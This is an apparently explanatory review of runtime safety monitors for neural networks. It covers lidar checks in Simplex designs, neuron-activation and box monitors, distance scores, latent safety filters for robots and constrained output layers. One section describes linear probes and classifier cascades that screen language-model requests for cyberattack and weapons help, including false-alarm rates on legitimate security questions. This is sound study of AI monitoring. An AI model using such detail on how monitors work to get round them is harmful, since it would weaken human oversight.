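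*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a working design. It first showed that a vehicle can avoid collisions without classifying obstacles. If obstacles occupy areas O₁, O₂ and so on, the vehicle is safe as long as it stays outside their union, which a monitor can find without identifying which part is a truck.

The monitor finds obstacles with Depth Clustering, a geometric algorithm that separates lidar points on the ground from points on objects. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), the same team established strict bounds on what this algorithm can detect, which they say nobody has achieved for neural perception. Under stated conditions, the algorithm always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

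y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. Suppose k is 0.01, b is 0.1 m, and every obstacle on the road is at least 0.5 m tall. The monitor is then certain to detect all of them within 40 m. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s², a car can stop within 40 m from about 19 m/s, or 69 km/h, and this becomes its highest safe speed. If obstacles may be only 0.3 m tall, the certain range falls to 20 m and the speed to 46 km/h. The bound thus turns a question about perception into a speed limit that a hard-coded limiter can enforce.

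This is the strongest counterexample to the claim that checking a vision network takes another network. The algorithm ran in 40 milliseconds on one processor core, and it addresses a serious kind of error. Bansal and colleagues reviewed four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control for which investigators had published reports. In three, the system didn't detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, the system kept changing a pedestrian's classification and ignored the person's presence. A lidar check would not have depended on the classification. But four crashes are a small sample, and Bansal and colleagues warn that these failures didn't necessarily cause the crashes. They evaluated the detection algorithm on real sensor data but tested the complete response in simulation, with errors they inserted themselves.

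The design detects only whether something is there, and its only response is a full stop. If the lidar registers a plastic bag drifting across the road as an obstacle, the car will stop for it. *Synergistic Simplex*, by an overlapping team, acknowledges that the earlier design can substantially reduce performance even when the network makes no mistakes. The sensor also adds cost, and *TRIM* (2026) notes that fitting extra sensors only for monitoring is not always cost-effective in production vehicles.

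In aviation, an automatic dive-recovery system compares an aircraft's path with a stored terrain map, so it doesn't have to recognise a mountain. Forsberg and colleagues describe a landing in which the main difficulty for a vision network changes as the aircraft descends. Far from the ground, the network must classify what it sees correctly, so that it doesn't mistake a highway for a runway. Close to the ground, the main danger is an object on the runway, and detecting it matters more than knowing whether it is a car or a fire truck. A range sensor could help detect the object. Satellite positioning and a map of runways could reject a highway several kilometres away, but if they were accurate and reliable enough to check every detail of the approach, the aircraft would hardly need the vision network.

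An independent measurement is therefore most useful when it checks something coarser than what the network determines. For pedestrian emergency braking, a coarse measurement is not enough. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a braking system in which radar estimates the time until the car would reach an object. When this time is under four seconds, the network must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios. Radar alone can't make the decision because the system must also avoid braking when there is no pedestrian. The network must therefore also reject false positive input "that does not resemble the training data". The designers could state the first condition in seconds, but they had to define the second by referring to the data. Bensalem and colleagues quote the slogan "data is the new specification" for this practice.

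### Checking consequences instead of reasoning

Supporters of fixed limits can reply that a monitor that can predict an action's effects doesn't need information about why the network produced it. A rule that forbids hard steering at high speed prevents a rollover however the network has interpreted the road. Salay and colleagues suggest restricting the learned component to a "safety envelope", a set of behaviours known to be safe. Because such rules concern the machine's motion, the specification problem hardly affects them.

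But many consequences depend on the surroundings, and something has to perceive those too. Suppose a van is travelling at 10 m/s with its wheels straight, either on an empty street or towards a child. A rule that uses only speed and steering can't distinguish the two cases, so it will either stop the van on the empty street or let it continue towards the child. Adding a lidar measurement would distinguish them, but telling whether a child is about to run into the road or is waiting for a bus would take more perception.

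*Synergistic Simplex* shows this difficulty in an actual design. A geometric obstacle detector can establish that something is straight ahead, but on a bend that may be a car parked beside the road. Knowing where the lanes are helps to judge which obstacles are in the vehicle's way, and a neural network supplies that information. According to the paper, certification standards prohibit a safety layer from using such unverifiable information. The paper derives conditions under which, it argues, the safety layer can use the lane network and keep its guarantee.

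In a graph of the software, each arrow shows how a fault in one function can spread to another. Two functions count as independent if no chain of arrows leads from one to the other. Lane detection and obstacle detection can meet this definition even if they use the same sensor data, because neither uses the other's output. This is weaker than statistical independence, since fog could impair both. The guarantee also concerns faults in obstacle detection, so it doesn't make the lane network's output correct.

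The design also reduces needless stops by letting the network revise an unsafe action. The safety layer first sends back the constraint that the action violates, and it stops the vehicle only if the network's second proposal is also unsafe. For instance, if the monitor has detected a parked van that the network missed, the network can plan a path around it. This gives the vehicle more flexibility, and the safety layer still checks every action before it reaches the motors.

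### Named variables between the network and the monitor

Another response is to change what the monitor receives from the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from 2026, proposes that learned perception should produce a "symbolic world model", an explicit record of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. An entry might record that object 7 is a pedestrian with probability 0.9, stands 12 m ahead and is 1 m from the kerb. Engineers can then write a rule such as "if a pedestrian is within 2 m of the planned path, stay below 20 km/h" and trace an alarm back to a requirement, neither of which they could do with the activation of a single unit in the network.

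Under the proposal, each output should include, besides a label, its uncertainty, the evidence for it, the time and place for which it is valid, and the conditions under which the network is reliable. When those conditions are not met, the network should output "unknown" instead of a guess. One of the agenda's examples is NeuroSymLand, in which a drone's perception software converts what it detects into probabilistic statements about the scene. A reasoning program uses these statements to assess safety before the drone decides where to land.

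This would answer the objection that values inside a network have no meaning for safety engineers, since the monitor would read variables that people had defined. The monitor would still depend on the network's perception. According to the agenda, if a pedestrian is missing from the record, later reasoning can be formally correct about a world that doesn't match the real one. The conversion can also turn an uncertain relation into a definite fact. People still have to write the rules, and the agenda points out that "maintain a safe distance" has a precise meaning only once engineers have stated the context, the uncertainty and the assumptions about the surroundings. The agenda reports no test of the complete design and treats the accuracy of the conversion as an open research problem.

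Named variables can also cost expressiveness in the strict sense, if the controller has to use them too. Let h be the learned representation, s(h) the named variables computed from it, and π the controller that chooses an action from s(h). If two situations have different representations h₁ and h₂ but s(h₁) = s(h₂), then

π(s(h₁)) = π(s(h₂)),

and the vehicle must act identically in both. For example, two pedestrians might stand still at the kerb, each 12 m ahead. One is reading a phone, while the other has leaned forward to step out. If the variables record only class, position and speed, the two are identical. The controller must slow down for both or for neither, even if h contained enough information to tell them apart. Engineers could add a variable for posture, but only if they had thought of it and could train the network to supply it.

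A controller that works directly from sensor data avoids this loss, because it can learn to use any pattern that helps. Salay and colleagues still recommend against such end-to-end designs in vehicles, because they don't fit the standard's assumption of separate, stable components and in some cases need exponentially more training data than a system with a programmed structure. So named variables narrow the range of functions a system can represent, but they may make a good function easier to learn from the available data.

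Designers could also send the named variables only to the monitor and let the controller use the full representation, so the controller would lose no information. But the monitor would be checking a record that the controller doesn't use, so a pedestrian could appear in the record while the controller acted as if the road were empty. A rule on the final command could still catch that error if the record was right.

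## The case for monitoring the learned representation

A monitor can also read the representation that the controller itself uses, so that both work from the same record. Suppose the network's early layers compute the representation z = Φ(x) from an input x, and its later layers compute the output Ψ(z). A representation monitor M reads z and accepts or rejects the case. The whole system then returns

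F(x) = Ψ(z) if M accepts z, and the fallback's output otherwise.

The monitor doesn't change the network's weights, and the output stays the same in every case the monitor accepts. The network therefore keeps its full expressiveness in the strict sense. The system loses only the correct outputs that the monitor rejects, which reduces its availability.

Supporters argue that monitoring the learned representation avoids the specification problem. Nobody has to write down what a pedestrian looks like, because the network has already learned features that separate pedestrians from other things, and the monitor can compare new features with recorded ones. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) argues that a monitor that leaves the network unmodified preserves its certification and avoids retraining. The survey covers monitors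 of inputs, inner layers and outputs, and links inner-layer monitors most strongly to all three problems it considers: errors on familiar inputs, deliberate attacks, and out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training examples. It also concludes that no single monitor covers every risk.

### Recording which neurons are on

The simplest record of a layer is whether each neuron is on or off. In a network that replaces negative results with zero, a neuron is on when its value is above zero. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, treat this as the presence or absence of a feature. They build and use their monitor in five steps:

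1. After training, run the training images through the network again and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. For each image, take a layer near the output and write 1 for every neuron that is on and 0 for every neuron that is off.
3. Store the resulting patterns separately for each class.
4. Add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ positions.
5. At runtime, when the network assigns a new image to a class, raise an alarm if the image's pattern is not in the set for that class.

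The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of positions in which they differ. For example, 10110 and 10011 differ in the third and fifth positions, so their distance is 2. A layer of 40 neurons has 2⁴⁰ possible patterns, or about a trillion. With γ = 2, each stored pattern adds 40 neighbours at distance 1 and 780 at distance 2.

A binary decision diagram makes this practical by storing a large set of on-off patterns compactly. Looking up a pattern takes time at most proportional to the number of neurons. The diagrams stop being practical at around 200 neurons, so in larger layers Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons that most affect the output. They find these by calculating how much the output changes when each neuron's value changes.

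The monitor rejects almost anything new if γ is too small and accepts almost everything if it is too large. Cheng and colleagues tried several values on a network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. The network misread 1.19% of the validation images, or 119 in 10,000. The table converts the published rates into counts for 10,000 images.

| Permitted distance γ | Alarms | Wrong outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected |
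|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 37 | 684 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 75 | 157 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 100 | 41 |

As γ rises from 0 to 2, the availability cost falls from 6.84% to 0.41%, but the residual hazard rises from 0.37% to 1%. At γ = 2, the monitor misses five out of six errors.

The researchers also monitored the stop-sign class of a network that recognises German traffic signs, using a quarter of the 84 neurons in one layer. With γ = 0, the monitor rejected about a third of the images. With γ = 3, it rejected 4.58%, and the network had misclassified just over half of those.

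Cheng and colleagues suggest that developers could also use such a monitor to track how often new patterns appear across a fleet of vehicles. A rising rate would indicate that the roads no longer resemble the training data and that the network may need an update, even if many of the individual alarms concern correct outputs.

### Recording the range of each neuron

An on-off pattern discards the size of each value, so a neuron at 0.01 counts the same as a neuron at 50. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) keeps more information by recording the lowest and highest values each neuron takes on correctly classified training images.

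Suppose the monitor watches two neurons in the van's pedestrian detector. Three training images that the network correctly labelled "pedestrian" gave the values (0.2, 1.1), (0.4, 0.9) and (0.3, 1.3). The first neuron ranged from 0.2 to 0.4 and the second from 0.9 to 1.3, so the monitor stores the box

[0.2, 0.4] × [0.9, 1.3].

On the road, the network labels a new image "pedestrian" with the values (0.35, 1.0). The monitor accepts the label because both values are within range. Another image gives (0.9, 1.0), and the monitor flags it because 0.9 is above 0.4. An activation-pattern monitor would accept both images, since both neurons are on each time.

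Suppose the van passes a shop window, and the network labels a mannequin "pedestrian" with the values (0.25, 1.2). This point lies inside the box, so the monitor accepts the wrong output. A real pedestrian under an umbrella might give (0.45, 1.1), and the monitor would reject the correct output because the first value is 0.05 too high.

A box monitor for a real network works the same way, except that each class usually has several boxes. The values for one class often fall into separate groups, and a single box around all of them would enclose a lot of empty space. Henzinger and colleagues therefore sort the training values into clusters and draw the tightest box around each cluster. At runtime, the monitor accepts a label if the new values lie in any of the boxes for that class. It can also check several layers and accept the label only if the values pass this test at every layer.

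The monitor gets these limits from data, so nobody has to interpret the neurons. But an engineer still can't trace an alarm to a hazard.

The checks need little computation, at most 2d comparisons per box for a layer of d neurons. On a laptop, the box monitor checked 10,000 digit images in about 2 seconds while monitoring four layers. In the same comparison, an activation-pattern monitor took 17 seconds with one layer of 40 neurons, and the computer ran out of memory building one for 84 neurons.

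Henzinger and colleagues tested whether boxes could detect objects from unfamiliar classes. They trained networks on some of the classes in an image collection and then ran them on all the classes. A network trained only on the digits 0 to 4 must still give a 7 one of those five labels, and it often does so with high confidence. A threshold on the confidence score therefore did poorly when the network had been trained on few classes. In those cases, boxes in several layers detected more of the unfamiliar digits than boxes in any one layer. The test concerns new classes, and the researchers treat errors on familiar classes as a separate problem for other methods.

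### Errors that leave no trace in the representation

The mannequin exposes a limit on every monitor that reads only z. If two inputs x₁ and x₂ have the same representation, then

Φ(x₁) = Φ(x₂) ⇒ M(Φ(x₁)) = M(Φ(x₂)),

and the monitor must accept both or reject both. If a person in dark clothes at night gives the same values as an empty road, no rule on those values can reveal the mistake. A more precise shape than a box would not help, since the information is no longer there. This is an extreme case of the correlated failures that make engineers want a guard with a different sensor. A lidar check could still detect that person.

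In practice the two representations will rarely be identical, and some trace is more likely to survive in earlier layers, which hold more of the original detail. There is some evidence that using earlier layers helps catch missed objects, the error that fixed checks on a detector's output handle worst. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a 2024 monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues that reads several layers of a lidar detector to detect missed objects. Earlier layers were more useful for this than the final layer.

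### What the "sure guarantee" covers

Cheng and colleagues claim that an activation-pattern monitor gives a "sure guarantee", which they think makes it easier to certify than a statistical detector. They argue that the stored set contains every pattern that correctly classified training images of a given class produced, so if a new pattern is outside the set, none of those images produced it. This holds however the road differs from the test data, whereas a probability estimated on test images may be wrong on a real road.

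The guarantee is valid, but it concerns the pattern and not the output. Let Z be the stored set for the class that the network chose, and let p be the new pattern. The monitor guarantees that

p ∉ Z ⇒ no recorded training image produced p.

A safety engineer needs a different statement:

the output is wrong ⇒ p ∉ Z.

The monitor's construction does not guarantee that an accepted output is correct. With γ = 2, the digit monitor accepted 100 of the 119 wrong outputs. An alarm does not establish that the output is wrong either, since 41 of the 60 alarms were for digits that the network had classified correctly. For stop signs, about 45% of the alarms at the least sensitive setting were for correct outputs.

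Henzinger and colleagues prove that every alarm from a converged monitor is genuine, meaning that the input doesn't belong to the class the network chose. A monitor is converged if no further image of a known class would enlarge any of its boxes, a condition that is hard to meet. The researchers simulated convergence by adding the test images of the known classes to the boxes before running the monitor on the same images. This necessarily eliminated the false alarms, and the monitor's ability to detect new classes often barely changed.

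Nobody could show that a pedestrian monitor for real roads had converged, because that would require every image of a pedestrian that the camera might ever record. The traffic-sign collection had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, which was too few for the boxes to converge sufficiently, so the researchers used coarser clusters and enlarged every box by 10%. Convergence also wouldn't help with the mannequin, because the theorem covers alarms and the monitor raises none for it.

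An engineer could still use the guarantee in a safety case as evidence that the monitor reports every departure from the recorded patterns. Linking these departures to actual errors would require separate statistical evidence.

### Measuring distance and density

A box gives a yes-or-no answer, and its edges can be arbitrary. In the worked example, the box excludes the point (0.41, 0.9), which is 0.01 from a training case, but includes the corner (0.2, 0.9), which is 0.2 from the nearest one. A distance score instead measures how far a new point is from the training cases, and engineers choose the distance that triggers an alarm.

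The plainest version measures the straight-line distance from the centre of the training cases, which gives a ball in place of a box. Henzinger and colleagues tried this and found balls too coarse, because a ball has the same radius in every direction while neurons have different ranges. Dividing by each neuron's spread corrects for this:

D(v) = √( ((v₁ − μ₁)/s₁)² + ((v₂ − μ₂)/s₂)² + … ),

where μᵢ is the average value of neuron i in training and sᵢ is its standard deviation. For the three pedestrian images, the averages are 0.3 and 1.1 and the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.2. The point (0.41, 0.9) then scores 1.49 and the corner (0.2, 0.9) scores 1.41, so the two get almost the same treatment. The flagged point (0.9, 1.0) scores 6.02.

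With a threshold of 2, the monitor would now accept both the pedestrian under the umbrella, who scores 1.5, and the mannequin, which scores 0.71. The better measure of distance has removed the false alarm but not the missed error. The Mahalanobis distance, a common refinement, also accounts for neurons whose values rise and fall together.

Any distance from a single centre can mislead when a class forms separate groups. If adults and children produce two distant clusters, their average lies in the gap between them, where there are no training cases at all, yet a point there would score zero. A density score avoids this by estimating how common similar points were in training:

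p(v) = (1/n) × the sum of K(v − vᵢ) over all n training cases,

where K is a function that is largest at zero and shrinks with distance. The monitor raises an alarm when p(v) is low. Henzinger and colleagues trace the use of statistical likelihood in such monitors to a 1993 proposal by Christopher Bishop, and consider it expensive to compute. With 60,000 stored cases of 40 values each, a direct calculation takes 2.4 million subtractions per image, compared with at most 80 comparisons for one box.

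### Linear probes in language models

All of these monitors can work from examples of correct operation alone. A linear probe, by contrast, learns from labelled examples of harmless and harmful cases, so it can detect a particular danger instead of flagging anything unfamiliar. Developers of large language models now use probes to screen for requests that could help someone cause serious harm.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a list of numbers xⱼ for each token j in every layer. The simplest probe takes these lists from a layer near the middle, multiplies each by a list of weights w and averages the results over the n tokens:

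s = (1/n) (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ).

It then adds a constant and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the system can refuse the request or examine it further. Training sets the weights and the constant so that the scores match the labels as closely as possible.

Checking every request with a second, comparably capable language model could double the running cost. A probe costs far less to run because it reads numbers the first model has already computed. If a probe reads 4,000 numbers for each token, the simplest kind needs about 4,000 multiplications, while a language model needs billions. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of their probes at less than one ten-thousandth that of a language-model classifier.

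The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the type of request. The simplest probe wrongly flagged 1.05% of ordinary short coding requests and 11.41% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks, such as a question about how a past breach happened. The probe the researchers selected, which combines the token scores in a more elaborate way, reduced these rates to 0.7% and 6.71%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model used as the classifier, flagged 0.3% of the ordinary requests but 14.09% of the security questions. So even when the average rate is low, people who do legitimate security work can lose access much more often than other users.

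The researchers chose this balance when they set the threshold, giving a false alarm on an ordinary request 25 times the weight of one on a security question. They also tested a two-stage system in which the probe classifies the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the probe sent 8% of cases to Flash, the system had a lower error rate than either component alone, although the margins of error were wide. The researchers also report that such a system can have a lower error rate than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. Google has since deployed probes in public versions of Gemini.

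Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic. That figure includes any exchanges that really were harmful, so the rate of false refusals can't be higher. The system uses about one fortieth as much computation as a version in which a language model reads every exchange.

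The company's earlier screen, which had no probes, was more intrusive. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or 19 extra refusals. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the first stage of the newer system can raise many more false alarms than a user would accept as refusals, because it only decides which exchanges get a closer look.

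### Looking ahead in a learned model

A monitor that judges only the present input can be too late for a robot, whose actions may cause harm several steps later. Fixed limits deal with this through the recoverable set, which engineers calculate from equations of motion. Nobody has usable equations for loose sweets in a soft bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replaced the equations with learned components. Their latent safety filter has five parts:

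1. An encoder compresses camera images into a latent state z.
2. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state z′ from z and an action a. Together with the encoder, it forms a world model.
3. A failure classifier ℓ(z) returns a positive number for safe states and a negative one for states in which the failure is already visible. It learns from images that people have labelled.
4. A safety value V(z) estimates whether the robot can still avoid failure.
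5. At runtime, the filter predicts the state that would follow the proposed action. If its safety value is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the filter substitutes the action that its own safety policy considers safest.

The safety value satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }.

The maximum selects the best available action, and the minimum retains the lowest score along the way. Suppose a robot is about to lift an open bag, and the classifier gives the present state 0.8. If the robot lifts slowly, the next state scores 0.7 and the robot can keep later states at 0.6 or above, so the value of lifting slowly is 0.6. If it pulls sharply, the next state scores 0.5, but every later action leads to a spill that scores −0.4 or worse, so the value of pulling sharply is −0.4. The filter therefore blocks the pull, even though the next image would show no spill.

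One of the latent states contained 544 numbers, which is too many variables to calculate V exactly, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to approximate it. The algorithm trained on sequences that the world model generated, so the robot didn't have to spill anything more while the filter learned.

The researchers first tested the method on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, because the correct answer for this task can be computed. Using images and the car's heading, the filter classified 97.6% of states correctly, and its safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states where a collision was avoidable. A comparison filter that was given the car's true position and motion succeeded from 246. When the researchers left right turns out of the training data, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision.

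In the second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a rule against collisions would have been too strict. In one recorded failure, the safety value indicated at step 14 that the blocks would fall, and they had fallen by step 28. Over 50 trials, the unfiltered controller knocked over a red block in 36% and succeeded in 64%. With the filter, it knocked one over in 20% and succeeded in 80%.

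The third test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The training data consisted of 1,000 recordings of the arm moving at random, 150 of a person picking up the bag without a spill, and 150 of a person spilling the sweets. To get an unsafe controller, the researchers trained one on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed from inside. With an unsealed bag, this controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance in about 3% of such experiments. A well-trained controller worked equally well with and without the filter, which suggests that the filter seldom interfered unnecessarily on this task.

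The same filter also prevented spills when the Skittles bags were other colours or the tablecloth was black. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder could identify the bags as similar, but the dynamics model had not been trained on how stiffer bags move. A van's fixed limiter has the same problem when the van carries a heavy load, but an engineer can see which number in the limiter's equations to correct.

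The researchers acknowledge that their implementation has no formal assurance, since the world model, the classifier and the safety value may all contain errors. The filter can also prevent only failures that the world model can predict, so the training data must include examples of them. A robot can spill sweets 150 times with little harm, but designers of road vehicles could not collect collisions with pedestrians that way and would have to rely on simulation, staged tests or records of past crashes.

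### A new constraint from a single image

A latent safety filter normally keeps the definition of failure that it learned in training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user change that definition while the robot is in use. The user supplies an image of the outcome to avoid, such as sweets in one corner of a table. The encoder turns the image into a latent state z_c, and the filter treats the present state z as a failure if it is too similar to z_c. The safety value now depends on both states. To prepare it for constraints chosen later, the researchers trained it with random images from the robot's own recordings as the outcomes to avoid.

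The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. In a test with a simulated car, a filter that applied this measure directly to the latent states judged 48% of unsafe states to be safe. The researchers then trained a small extra network, called a projector, to convert latent states into a form in which similarity reflects closeness to the failure. This reduced the figure to 8%. The latent states evidently held information about danger, but their overall similarity was a poor measure of it.

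Agrawal and colleagues use calibration to set how similar two images must be to count as showing the same failure. People label pairs of images as matching or not, and the researchers choose a similarity threshold that a set share of the matching pairs meet. With 99 matching pairs and a target of 90%, 90 pairs must meet it. A new matching pair from the same source as the calibration pairs then has at least a 90% chance of meeting the threshold. This guarantee covers only the similarity measure. The researchers also apply the threshold to the safety value, assuming that the errors in approximating that value are small.

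The researchers tested the adaptable filter on a robot arm that swept chocolates across a table with a brush. They recorded 30 sweeps towards various forbidden areas and replayed them with the filter on. The single adaptable filter had a higher success rate than a set of three fixed filters, each made for one area. When the forbidden area lay between two that the fixed filters were made for, only the adaptable filter detected the danger.

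The method still needs a specification. To train the projector, Agrawal and colleagues labelled images by the positions of the objects on the table, which a program can calculate. People had therefore already chosen position as the property that mattered, and a user who wanted to forbid crushed chocolates would need a projector trained on different labels. The filter also adapts only to images like those in the world model's training data, so a user can't yet use it to forbid an outcome that the robot has never recorded.

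## The case for building the limit into the network

A latent safety filter, like the other monitors described so far, acts on a proposal the network has already made. Specialists in network design would rather make unsafe proposals impossible. In *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020) suggest confining a network's outputs to safe ones from the start, instead of having a second algorithm watch for dangerous outputs and intervene. If the limit is in place during training, the network learns to do its task within it. Nobody then has to choose an alarm threshold or design a fallback for when the alarm sounds.

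The main tool is the output constraint layer, whose simplest form is decades old. A sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so a network that multiplies the result by 50 can never output a speed above 50 km/h. Recent designs handle limits that change with the situation, such as a car's highest safe acceleration, which depends on the distance to the car ahead.

### ConstraintNet

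Brosowsky and colleagues work at the carmaker Porsche and the FZI research centre. Their network, ConstraintNet, mainly handles permitted sets that are convex polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides and no dents, such as an interval, a triangle or a pyramid. Every point in such a shape is a weighted average of its corners, so the network computes the weights instead of the point. For corners v₁ to v_M, the earlier layers produce M numbers z₁ to z_M, and the final layer calculates

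pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_M)), y = p₁v₁ + … + p_Mv_M.

The weights pᵢ are positive and add up to 1, so the output y lies in the polytope whatever the earlier layers have learned.

Suppose a car may choose any acceleration from −3.5 to 1 m/s². These two values are the corners, and weighting them by 0.4 and 0.6 gives a command of −0.8 m/s². If the car ahead then brakes and the upper corner drops to −2 m/s², the same weights give −2.6 m/s². The earlier layers therefore receive the corners as an extra input, so they can adjust the weights when the permitted set changes. In training, the researchers pair each example with randomly drawn sets that contain the right answer, and the network learns to give that answer for all of them.

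Brosowsky, in *Constrained Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Environments*, tested ConstraintNet on photographs of faces. The network had to locate the nose and both eyes inside a given box, with the eyes above the nose and the left eye to the left of the right eye. Its mean squared error was 9.7, compared with 17.4 for a network without limits. The boxes surrounded the true positions and so provided information about the answer, which makes it fairer to compare ConstraintNet with a network that had the same boxes and moved forbidden outputs to the nearest permitted point. That network's error was 10.4, and it took 68 seconds to process the 19,961 test images. ConstraintNet took 34 seconds, about as long as the network without limits.

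### Projection layers

Moving a forbidden output to the nearest permitted point is called projection. For a single limit of the form a·y ≤ b, the formula is short:

P(y) = y − a × max(0, a·y − b) / ‖a‖².

Suppose a network has two outputs and the second must not exceed the first. This limit corresponds to a = (−1, 1) and b = 0. The output (3, 5) breaks the limit by 2, and the layer replaces it with (4, 4).

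With several limits, finding the nearest point usually means solving an optimisation problem for every input. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, found a formula that avoids this for limits of the form

l(x) ≤ A(x)y ≤ u(x),

where the matrix A and the bounds l and u can depend on the input x. Each row of A describes one limit. The layer moves every quantity that breaks its limit exactly to the bound and leaves the others unchanged. The formula works only if some output satisfies all the limits and the rows of A are independent, so a controller with two outputs can have at most two rows. For other convex sets, Min and Azizan fall back on an optimisation solver.

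The fast formula doesn't always choose the nearest permitted point. Suppose the limits are y₂ ≤ 0 and y₂ − 0.1y₁ ≤ 5, and the network outputs (0, 1). This output breaks only the first limit, and the nearest permitted point is (0, 0). But the layer has to keep y₂ − 0.1y₁ at 1, so it returns (−10, 0). If (0, 0) was the ideal output, the correction increases the error from 1 to 10.

### Self-correcting classifiers

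A classifier's output is a ranking of classes, for which "nearest point" has no obvious meaning. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) sets limits on the ranking instead. Its main example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The system uses a table of about 2 gigabytes to choose between five instructions: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means no change. The table is too large for many drones, so other researchers proposed compressing it into 45 small networks. Those networks violated some of the safety properties that experts had written for them.

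One property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the highest score when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Suppose a network scores it 0.9, a weak left turn 0.7 and everything else lower. The self-correcting layer has to put another instruction first while keeping as much of the original order as it can, so it moves the weak left turn to the top. The property is only a partial specification, so the network still has to learn the right instruction from data.

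The researchers prove that the layer keeps the network's first choice whenever the rules permit a ranking with that choice at the top, so a correct answer can become wrong only if the rules forbid it. The layer abstains only when the rules contradict each other for an input. Checking arbitrary ranking rules can take impractically long in the worst case, but on three standard test sets the layer added between 0.26 and 0.82 milliseconds, regardless of the network's size.

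### What a limit costs in expressiveness

A similar result holds for projection. Let y* be the ideal output for an input x, let y be the output before projection, and let P(y) be the point nearest to y in a convex permitted set C(x). If y* is in C(x), then

‖P(y) − y*‖ ≤ ‖y − y*‖,

so projection never moves the output further from the ideal. Min and Azizan prove this with a triangle whose corners are y, P(y) and y*. If y is outside the set, the angle at P(y) is at least a right angle, because the set has no dents and P(y) is its nearest point to y. The side opposite this angle, from y to y*, is therefore the longest. For example, if the ideal acceleration is 0.5 m/s², the network proposes 2 and the limit is 1, the error falls from 1.5 to 0.5.

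If the correct output y* is outside the permitted set C(x), every permitted output has an error of at least the distance from y* to C(x). Suppose a child runs into the road and the car should brake at 6 m/s², but its limit allows only 3.5 m/s². The error is then at least 2.5 m/s², no matter how large the network is or how long it trains. This unavoidable error comes from a limit that excludes the right answer, not from the projection.

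Min and Azizan extend this to whole functions. The universal approximation theorem states that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy. Min and Azizan prove that a network with their layer can do the same for any such function that obeys the limits. This also holds for the fast formula, because the formula can multiply an error only by a bounded factor, and a larger network can make the original error as small as necessary. Their theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that the network will be small enough to run in a car.

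A correct limit can even improve accuracy, because it gives the network information that the examples don't contain. Min and Azizan trained networks on 50 points of a curve between −1.2 and 1.2, then tested them between −2 and 2. The limits kept the curve out of certain regions across the whole range. The mean squared error was 0.16 with the layer that enforced the limits and 1.85 without it.

Brosowsky's network was not allowed to place an eye lower than the nose. This limit was wrong for a portrait rotated by 70 degrees, in which the left eye was lower than the nose. The network placed the eye slightly too high and the nose slightly too low, which was close to the smallest error the limit allowed.

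The result for projection also depends on the permitted set being convex. Suppose a van can pass an obstacle at least 1 m to the left or at least 1 m to the right, and the ideal path is 1 m to the right. If the network proposes a path 0.1 m to the left, the nearest permitted path is 1 m to the left, so projection increases the error from 1.1 m to 2 m. Engineers could make the set convex by choosing one side beforehand, but the wrong choice would exclude the ideal path.

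### The price of obeying a strict limit

In another test, Min and Azizan trained networks to steer a simulated vehicle past two elliptical obstacles while keeping down a cost that combined control effort and distance from the target state. They used a control barrier function to turn each obstacle into a limit on the vehicle's commands. A network with nothing to enforce the limits had an average cost of 422 but broke them severely. A network penalized for violations averaged 480 and still broke them slightly. The network with the built-in layer never broke them and averaged 519, about 8% more than the penalized network.

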